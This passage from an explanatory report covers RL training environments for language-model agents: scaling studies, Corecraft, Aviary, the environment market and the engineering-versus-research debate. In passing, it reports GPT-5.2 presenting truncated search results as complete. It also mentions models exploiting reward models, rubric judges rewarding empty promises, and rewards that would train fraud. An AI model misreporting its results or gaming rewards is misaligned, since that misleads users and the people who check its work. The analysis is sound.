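The exponents describe the effect of doubling a pool, so a builder has to compare what doubling each pool would cost. He and colleagues put the cost of generating an environment at $4.10, a task at $0.18 and an attempt at $0.02. They conclude that outside mathematics, where versions and tasks have similar exponents, tasks are the better purchase because each costs 23 times less, but this compares the cost of single items. With 256 environments and 10,240 tasks, doubling the environments costs about $1,050 and doubling the tasks about $1,840, so environments would be the better purchase. Tasks would be the better purchase for a builder who has many environments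 and few tasks.

The case against more attempts is much clearer. Going from 8 to 16 attempts at 256,000 pairings would cost about $41,000 at the same prices, for the smallest improvement of the three.

He and colleagues estimate that new worlds remain the best purchase up to about $40 each, but they suspect that a software project with a working harness and verifier costs more. The projects in SWE-smith cost only about $11 and nine minutes of work each, including all their tasks, so public code with existing tests may be cheap enough. A simulated company that experts fill with records by hand surely costs more than $40, though it may have other advantages.

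### Generated data at a discount

To measure how much a generated item is worth compared with an existing one, He et al. replaced part of a training pool with newly generated environments, tasks or attempts and calculated how many of the originals would have had the same effect. When half of the pool was new, a generated environment was worth about 0.7 of an original, a generated task a little over half, and a generated attempt about a third.

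In an outside comparison of three systems described in earlier sections, *Agent World Model* scored 0.71, *GenEnv* 0.66 and DreamGym, which imitates an environment with a language model, 0.59. Such a comparison is useful, but it used one language model, Qwen3-32B, as the generator for every method and only mathematics problems as tasks. These are quite far from the settings the systems were built for.

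Adding generated data eventually hurt performance. It fell 5% below that of the original pool at about 9 new environments per original environment, 3 new tasks per original task, or 1.4 new attempts per original attempt. He et al. attribute the different limits to how easily errors come to light. An environment made of code has to run, while a model's own attempts can repeat its existing habits uncorrected.

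However, the original mathematics problems were also synthetic, and the 256 original environments were what remained of 2,048 generator outputs after deduplication. The discounts therefore compare newly generated material with an older generated pool. The builder of the refund agent can't use them to judge how a generated case compares with a real customer's request.

### A recipe that does not follow from its equations

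He et al. combine the exponents, prices and discounts into a rule for allocating a growing budget $C$. Under this rule, the number of environments grows as $C^{0.34}$, tasks as $C^{0.27}$, attempts as $C^{0.13}$ and model size as $C^{0.26}$. A budget 32 times as large would cover 3.2 times as many environments, 2.5 times as many tasks, 1.6 times as many attempts and a model 2.5 times as large.

This can't be the solution to the problem they set. In their cost formula, the total is the sum of each quantity times its price, so these purchases would cost at most 3.2 times as much and leave about 90% of the larger budget unspent. The order is wrong too. At the optimum, the last dollar spent on each quantity must reduce the loss by the same amount, and their own derivation gives

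$$D_i \propto \lambda^{-1/(1+\alpha_i)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the loss reduction that one more unit of budget would bring. As the budget grows, $\lambda$ falls, and the quantities with the smallest exponents grow fastest. Environments may well deserve most of a small budget, but attempts should then grow faster than environments, the reverse of the printed rule. The stated computing budgets also look too small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, the weight updates for one run of the 4-billion-parameter model would take about 30 times the computation that the paper gives for the whole run.

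The measured comparisons don't depend on this derivation. In one, two runs of the same 8-billion-parameter model used the same number of tokens and amount of computation but divided them differently between environments, tasks and attempts, and their success rates differed by 14 points. In another, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts per pairing reached 51.3%, compared with 42.9% for a run that put nearly the whole budget into attempts. That gap is harder to interpret because the rule for the second run also keeps the model small.

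The study suggests that more attempts at familiar tasks are usually the worst use of extra money. A builder would need to run a small trial on their own work to find exactly how to divide the money between worlds, versions and tasks.

### Whether such laws hold in every environment

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind argue against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments. They studied a different question, so this is not the direct contradiction it may seem. They trained small networks from scratch in two games, Starpilot and Craftax, to see whether small runs could predict the best model size, best settings and final performance of a much larger run.

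The average game score predicted performance poorly because it doesn't rise smoothly as the agent learns. Zheng and colleagues replaced it with Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against one another. They reserved 1,024 game levels and treated each as a match between two agents, which the higher scorer won. The best rating rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax with every tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, an agent trained with ten times as much computation as another would win nearly 80% of their matches.

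These lines were fitted to runs of up to $10^{17}$ operations. Their win-rate predictions were off by about 6 percentage points at ten times that amount and about 11 points too high at a hundred times. The large Craftax run reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, but it used 135 billion frames of play, while the earlier agent used 4 billion.

Both games had useful scaling laws, but part of the Craftax results raises doubt because the trend reversed. A larger model was ahead at $10^{14}$ operations, a smaller one at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and the larger one again at $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agent first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting because the first level doesn't require it. The agent could then have reused the capacity it had used for fighting, so a larger model would have had no advantage,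 while the smaller one trained on more gameplay for the same computation. The agents' success rates at fighting and at entering the dungeon fit this explanation. A different learning algorithm might not show the reversal.

The two studies don't conflict. In their study of pretrained language models, He and colleagues vary the data and claim an order among three quantities in the settings they measured. Zheng and colleagues vary the total computation in one game at a time and distinguish their work from research on language models. The findings would conflict only if someone applied the exponents from mathematics problems to a task such as handling refunds without checking that they hold there.

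The games show that a smooth overall trend can mislead. A builder whose budget fell in the middle of the Craftax reversal would have picked the wrong model size by following the long-run trend. Zheng et al. also set a better standard of evidence than He et al. They tested the predictions for settings, model size and performance separately on runs ten times larger. He et al. tested their rule on one larger budget, in a domain they had already used to fit it.

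### From a computer shop to other software

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that training in a single world can still transfer beyond it. Corecraft, built by the data company Surge AI, is a simulated seller of computer parts, like a much larger version of the refund shop. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of 14 kinds, including orders, warranties and support tickets. People filled in the records, and experts wrote the tasks and their rubrics.

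The shop is awkward in some of the ways real software is. Its search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for a product, it received ten, which went back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. They used GRPO for one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each task. The reward was the share of rubric criteria that a model judge marked as met. In the tests on Corecraft, a task counted as solved only if the answer met every criterion.

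| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, 150 held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL, single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, parallel function calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The 150 held-out tasks come from a random split, so they share the shop, tools and rubric style of the training tasks. The retail tasks of τ²-bench have different tools and data, but they are also customer service for a shop. The best evidence of transfer comes from Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks across 32 applications, such as managing servers or grading coursework. The number of tasks that the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, so it also became more reliable. Its average number of turns per task rose from 28 to 33.

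Corecraft's gains transferred much better than those in *Endless Terminals*, which nearly disappeared on an outside benchmark. But the results are only loosely comparable, because GLM 4.6, the model trained on Corecraft, is far larger than those in *Endless Terminals* and could already use tools well. It may have needed only a little practice to apply skills it had.

Mehta and colleagues credit the transfer to the variety of tasks, the expert rubrics and the realistic workflows. Their experiment can't separate these causes, because they trained one model once and had no simplified version of the shop for comparison. Fully generated environments have produced gains of similar size. The 8-billion-parameter model trained in *Agent World Model* improved by 7.1 points on τ²-bench, and the model trained in Corecraft improved by 7.4 points on the benchmark's retail part. The models and starting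 scores differ too much to rank the two environments, but the results don't suggest that expert-built realism is necessary for transfer.

A fair test would compare three separate training runs of the same model: one on 1,000 tasks from Corecraft, one on 1,000 from a generated copy of it, and one on 125 from each of eight different companies. The last run would also show whether the advantage of new worlds in the study by He and colleagues extends to office work.

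As Mehta and colleagues describe it, the judge grades the agent's final response, so it may reward empty promises unless the criteria also refer to the shop's records.

### Specialists in molecular biology

Training can also aim for skill in one domain, without seeking transfer to others. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this in science. Its five environments cover school mathematics, questions about Wikipedia, questions about research papers, planning DNA cloning, and finding changes that make proteins more stable. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on the cloning and research-paper tasks.

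The model first imitated successful attempts by a larger model. It then went through expert iteration, in which it attempted the tasks, the program kept the attempts that scored above a threshold and discarded the rest, and the model trained on the growing collection before trying again. Later projects have kept the imitation stage, now called a warm start, but many have replaced expert iteration with GRPO or PPO, which also learn from failed attempts.

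On the cloning questions, the untrained model succeeded 1% of the time, so it had almost no successes of its own to learn from. Imitating 2,841 demonstrations raised its score by a large amount, and eight rounds of expert iteration added another 14 points. On the research-paper questions, its score rose from 30% to 72%, mostly from imitating 430 demonstrations. The program gave more practice on questions the model often failed, which may explain part of the small gain after imitation. The research-paper test had only 49 questions, so each is worth about 2 points.

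Narayanan and colleagues then let the agent answer each question 32 times and took the most common answer, which added roughly 20 points on both tests. This was affordable because one attempt at a cloning question cost $0.00066, about a hundredth of the price with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested. With enough votes, the small model beat the Claude agent on cloning questions, but it didn't on research-paper questions when both could vote. Voting works here because the questions are multiple choice. The refund agent could vote on a decision before acting, but it couldn't issue 32 refunds and then choose among them.

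The cloning agent did better on its training questions than on new ones, and its attempts became shorter and less varied as training went on. Each environment had a separate training run, so the results don't show whether practice in cloning helps an agent read papers.

### What developers of open models disclose

Developers train large open models across many domains at once, so they could show how much each kind of practice contributes. NVIDIA reports that it trained Nemotron 3 Super with reinforcement learning on 37 datasets and 21 verifiers, using about 1.2 million attempts, or an average of about 57,000 per verifier. A single mathematics run of the 8-billion-parameter model in the study by He and colleagues used 2 million attempts, and the whole Corecraft run used about 16,000.

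Such counts are hard to compare because attempts vary so much in size. He and colleagues measured an average of 3 steps and 2,600 tokens for a mathematics attempt, and 18 steps, 11,400 tokens and 41 seconds of checking by the verifier for a software attempt. The number of verifiers is also a weak guide to variety, because one verifier can serve hundreds of software projects and 21 verifiers could all check work in similar settings.

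DeepSeek and the developers of GLM-5 have described in detail how they run large numbers of attempts. This helps others build the same machinery, but neither the descriptions nor the number of attempts can show how much the model learned from them. Showing that would require the model's scores after supervised training and again after reinforcement learning, reported separately for familiar and unfamiliar environments. Narayanan and colleagues reported the two stages separately for a small model in 2024, so the measurement is not difficult.

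NVIDIA reported its own training figures, with no outside measurement of what the reinforcement learning added. Surge AI wrote the Corecraft tasks, trained the model and reported the results, but it used a private evaluation service for the Toolathlon benchmark. That makes the Toolathlon result the closest to an independent test of transfer.

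## Is the remaining work engineering or research?

The recipe behind Corecraft, the simulated seller of computer parts, is public, and an insurance company could follow it with its own records and experts. Many people who train agents therefore regard the remaining work as engineering. They think a new domain needs an environment, a grader, data and compute, but no new principle.

### What supporters claim

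In Patel's 2025 interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that even if progress in algorithms stopped, the current ones could automate white-collar work, given enough of the right kinds of data. His colleague Trenton Bricken thought automating that work would be worth the money even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model".

Douglas applied the same reasoning to computer use, which then lagged well behind coding. He saw no fundamental difference between the two, though computer use is harder to turn into a feedback loop, and he expected that enough effort would solve it. Patel asked whether an agent would reliably do his taxes by the end of 2026. Douglas answered that it depended on whether someone cared enough to train a model to interpret the tax code.

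Douglas and Bricken claim that working on a domain produces skill in that domain. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that sells environments to AI labs, go further in *How to fully automate software engineering*. They accept that reinforcement learning tends to produce narrow skills that generalise poorly, but call this "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They expect richer and more diverse environments to produce general agents, and eventually agents that learn from their own successes and failures at work.

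In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also estimate how much practice this would take. They report that DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take one person about six years, working day and night. They estimate that using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining a leading model would take about a thousand times more practice, or roughly 10,000 years of tasks. To get that many tasks, they propose replication training, in which an agent receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to reproduce its behaviour exactly. The original program supplies the right answers. They doubt that this would be enough for management or for planning outside software.

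Claims that the remaining work is engineering are hard to refute. If an agent still fails after training, a supporter can always say that it had too little data or the wrong kind. To test such a claim, someone has to specify the training procedure and estimate the effort in advance.

### Evidence from people who do the work

Published training runs support the claim about single domains. *Endless Terminals* and *AgentGym-RL* both produced large gains on tasks similar to their training tasks. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raised an open 72-billion-parameter model from 11% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, and offers its lessons as a blueprint for other interactive agents. The trained model also solved 35% and 31% of two newer sets of issues, so familiarity with one benchmark probably doesn't explain its score. But all three benchmarks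 involve repairing software, which usually comes with tests.

Robotics researchers had reached a similar view of where the effort goes. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) write that most practitioners leave the learning algorithm alone and instead redesign what the robot observes, which actions it can take, what earns a reward and how the simulation behaves, until the robot behaves well. They consider this the main bottleneck and want researchers to automate it. Their position only partly supports the engineering claim, because people can shape an environment by hand, but doing so automatically for many different tasks is still a research goal.

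The best account of this work for language models is by Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups, frontier labs and newer labs. The interviewees mostly describe a production problem. One founder said the main bottleneck is maintaining quality while scaling up, and that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried about contractors secretly using a language model to do the job. Another founder said that domain knowledge and prompting skill matter more than machine-learning skill for creating tasks. Mechanize likewise tells applicants they need no machine-learning experience.

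*What working at Mechanize is like* describes how the company's engineers make a task. One engineer takes about a week to think of the task, build a grader and find out why current models fail. Coding agents write most of the code. Checking the grader takes the most time, because the first version is rarely good enough. In one example, the instructions were to push the work to the main branch, but the agent made its own copy of the project and pushed to the main branch there. The grader checked only the original project, so the attempt scored zero. The engineer has to find such misunderstandings by reading many attempts, then revise the task and run it again.

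None of this requires a new principle. Barber and Denain's interviews are good evidence of what building environments involves, but they can't show that enough environments would produce a general agent. The questions were about environments, and most people who sell environments have reason to consider them the bottleneck.

### The market in 2026

Specialised startups build many of the environments. Companies that used to sell human-labelled data, such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, now sell environments too, and their main advantage is staffing large projects quickly. AI developers also build their own, which avoids the vendors' margins and keeps their training priorities confidential. Makers of business software are natural partners because they know the unusual cases in their own products. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* lists Slack, Salesforce and Gmail among the products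 that builders copy.

Barber and Denain collected these prices, including one that they took from SemiAnalysis:

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a lab | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

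He et al. put the cost of a generated task at $0.18. A lab that buys tasks from people pays roughly a thousand to ten thousand times as much. Labs evidently think human work adds something, though no published experiment shows how much.

Demand has grown quickly. At Scale AI, another large data company, reinforcement learning rose from less than a quarter of the training work to more than half in about six months (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) cites an estimate of at least $17 billion for the industry in which experts teach and grade models, a broader category than environments. Mercor alone works with tens of thousands of these experts and pays some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. In July 2026 it acquired the environment builder Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune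 to build training environments for AI agents*). The next day, *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Nieva, 2026) reported that Mercor was seeking $500 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

Vendors can also sell the same product to several buyers. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported in autumn 2026 that American companies were selling roughly half a billion dollars' worth of training data to Chinese labs, some of it as environments. Reselling an environment costs almost nothing, and its value falls as models improve, so vendors have good reason to sell it widely and soon. Buyers have to keep replacing environments as they lose value.

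### What critics think is missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, disputes that more environments are enough. In Patel's 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He described a coding model that fixes one bug by adding another, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. One of his explanations is that developers, perhaps without meaning to, design environments that resemble the tests they want to score well on. If the resulting skills don't generalise, the model performs better on those tests than in real work.

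Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first.

This argument doesn't contradict Douglas and Bricken, because the first student's practice worked. Sutskever also said that better value functions, the predictions a critic makes in PPO, would only help developers reach the same reinforcement learning results faster. He disputes the view that enough practice in enough domains will produce what the second student had before practising. He had no procedure for producing it, which makes it a research problem. But his evidence consists mostly of impressions of models from 2025 and an analogy, and he runs a company that is betting on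 research.

Chetan Rane, who leads Scale AI's work on agents and environments, takes a position in between. He told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalisation, "but there are fundamental limitations". His view warrants some caution because Scale profits if every domain needs its own environments. But Mechanize would also profit if a huge variety of environments produced general agents, so we can't tell from commercial interest which company is right.

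Andrej Karpathy's doubts concern rewards. In an August 2024 passage quoted by Willison, he called the reward model used in RLHF a "vibe check" that a language model soon learns to exploit. He also thought nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, because tasks such as summarising an article have no equivalent of winning a game. OpenAI released o1 later that year, and by the end of 2025 Karpathy credited training on verifiable tasks with producing strategies that look like reasoning. His point about open-ended work has held up better, though rubrics partly address it.

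Supporters concede much of this. Douglas's rule of thumb is that a model can probably apply any grading criteria an ordinary person could, but criteria that need expertise and taste are harder. He expected AI to contribute to Nobel-level science before it wrote a Pulitzer-worthy novel, because more of the steps in science can be checked. Erdil and colleagues admit that running a set of tests is far easier than judging whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent has understood a customer who has only a vague idea of what she wants.

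The investor Brian Zhan goes further in the abstract of his 2026 conference talk, *The RL Environment Land Grab*, calling human-made environments "gameable by construction" because people supply opinions, not measurements. He prefers rewards from the physical world, such as experiments on new materials. His criticism is too sweeping, because whether the refund table contains a payment of €40 is a fact, even though a person decided to check it. But the refund shop's search for "40" does fit his description.

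### Pace is a separate question

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that a sudden jump in ability is unlikely even if environments are the bottleneck and companies are about to get much better ones. He thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that progress would have slowed without further improvements to them. The trend looks smooth because many such advances add up, though each can seem like a breakthrough to the people working on it.

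Greenblatt's argument is about speed, and it is compatible with the remaining work being either engineering or research. He expects environment quality to matter a good deal over the following years, and he does not expect the trend to be slow. If the trend is extrapolated naively from 2025, AI systems would within three years complete half of all self-contained, easily verified tasks that take a professional a month.

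Progress could beat the trend if models built their own environments. Greenblatt guessed that a good new class of environments takes human engineers a few days to build, so a model would have to do day-long tasks with at least 80% reliability to build one mostly alone. In 2025 he put this about three years away, and expected models to help people build environments well before then. NVIDIA's demonstration with Codex is consistent with this gradual shift, since a person chose the star-counting task and the training method. Greenblatt's argument is weak in one respect. He infers how much past environments contributed from the overall trend, and outsiders can't check this because labs don't publish what each improvement added.

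### One test for each part of the scaffold

A part of the training scaffold counts as engineering if a team in a new domain can follow a known procedure and reasonably expect it to work with enough effort. Otherwise it still needs research.

| Part | Is there a procedure that works in a new domain? | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Yes, for software that a team can copy and reset | Realistic people and slow physical processes |
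| Checkable rewards | Yes, with many rounds of attack and repair | Nobody can be sure of having found every exploit |
| Uncheckable rewards | Partly, if experts can write down what good work is | Taste, and effects that appear much later |
| Weight updates | Mostly | Settings need trial and error, especially for very long attempts |
| Tasks and demonstrations | Yes | The current model must succeed at least sometimes |
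| Transfer | No | More varied worlds help, but by an unpredictable amount |
| Learning across attempts | Only where the agent can safely try again | Lasting improvement after release |

The refund shop passes most of this test. A competent team could build the database, write the refund check, collect old conversations and start training with GRPO. It should expect broken tasks, price lists and perhaps a collapsed run, but earlier projects have shown how to look for these problems. The main open question inside the shop is how to reward an explanation that leaves the customer satisfied, and a rubric would probably be good enough.

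Feedback is slower in some domains. Douglas pointed out that progress in biology depends partly on how long cells take to grow, however much compute a lab has. A model can still try, be scored and be updated, but each round could take weeks. An accurate simulation of the experiment would be faster, but for many biological questions nobody has one.

Transfer is the most important entry for the engineering claim. The team can train on eight shops and measure how the agent does in a ninth, but it can't work out that score beforehand or know how many more shops would raise it to 95%. The experiments by He and colleagues and the Corecraft run both found real transfer, so it's reasonable to expect variety to help. But that expectation rests on a measured tendency, whereas a team that repairs a faulty refund check knows what the repair should achieve. If Douglas and Bricken are right, a developer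 can avoid the research problem, at great expense, by building an environment for every kind of work that matters.

Learning on the job would reduce that cost, since the agent could pick up a new shop's rules without another training run. LaMer and ORBIT show that a model can learn to use earlier attempts, but only on tasks that reset. In 2025 Douglas expected models to start learning on the job within a year or two and thought the obstacles were more social than technical. Patel disagreed, because the models he used forgot everything at the end of a session. Douglas's own examples suggest a technical problem too. Users' approval can be a terrible reward, and when he rejects a coding model's suggestion and finishes the job himself, the suggestion may have been 90% right. Learning on the job remains a research problem until someone finds a reliable way to interpret such signals.

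### Why engineering can still be expensive

Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, that would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Mechanize's target of 10,000 years of practice is larger, at about 88 million hours, or 11 million tasks if each would take a person eight hours. At the same prices, these would cost $2 billion to $22 billion. Generated tasks would cost far less, but the main concern would then be their quality.

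Mechanize has an argument for paying more per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the compute spent on one task in one training run as

$$500{,}000\ \text{tokens} \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{tokens}} \times 64\ \text{attempts} = \$480$$

If a lab uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400, and saving money on the task makes little sense. This total is probably high, because it assumes 500,000 tokens, a forecast for a year ahead when about 100,000 was typical at the time, and $15, the price customers paid for Grok 4. Greenblatt's rough estimate for a hard software task is $10 to $1,000, but he agrees that a lab could reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on training in it.

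Reinforcement learning uses so much compute partly because each attempt yields so little information. As Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains, pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, while an agent may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it gets any feedback. The information in a pass-or-fail score with pass rate $p$ is

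$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is at most 1 bit, when $p$ is 0.5. At a pass rate of 2%, it is 0.14 bits. An attempt of 500,000 tokens can therefore produce less information than one coin toss, although the update may still use it to strengthen many useful habits at once.

Even so, labs spend far more in total on compute than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. A lab with that budget can afford a lot of engineering that a refund desk can't.

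### Why it can still be slow

At one task per engineer per week, 11 million tasks would occupy about 220,000 engineers for a year. Mechanize has around 35 staff. Automation will speed this up, and Mechanize already uses coding agents for most of the work, but repairs to a grader have to happen one after another. An engineer can't judge the latest repair until new attempts at the task have finished, and attempts take longer as tasks get harder.

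There are also many occupations left to cover. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have even one task with at least five prompts in its collection of public benchmarks for agents. This count leaves out labs' private environments, and Mercor has a commercial interest in the gaps because it sells the missing material. Still, it is easy to believe that coverage is uneven, with computer and mathematical jobs mostly covered but only 12 of 89 healthcare occupations.

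Someone who thinks the remaining work is engineering can still expect it to take a long time. In Patel's interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, Patel asked why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years, and Besiroglu was only slightly more optimistic than Erdil. Douglas, by contrast, thought a drop-in white-collar worker was very likely within two years and almost certain within five. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Erdil meant everything a person can do remotely. Erdil and colleagues expect software engineering to be among the first jobs AI changes but among the last it takes over completely.

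Time pressure can also lower quality. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert on a contract for a leading lab. Her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the number of workers on the project tripled. We can't tell from one account how common this is, but someone who loses pay for taking longer has little reason to check whether a rubric rewards the wrong answer.

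### Why it can still be dangerous

A known procedure will also train an agent to do harm if harmful behavior is rewarded. Douglas gave the example of rewarding an agent for making money on the internet. This training task is good in that its outcome is easy to measure, but both fraud and honest trade would earn the reward, and the procedure would train the agent equally well in either.

An agent can learn dangerous skills even when its grader works perfectly. Practice at finding bugs makes an agent better at both repairing software and breaking into it, and ChinaTalk raises similar concerns about environments for biology. Reselling environments can also spread their faults. If several labs buy the refund shop with its search for "40", they could all train agents that answer customers with price lists, and each lab would have to discover the fault for itself.
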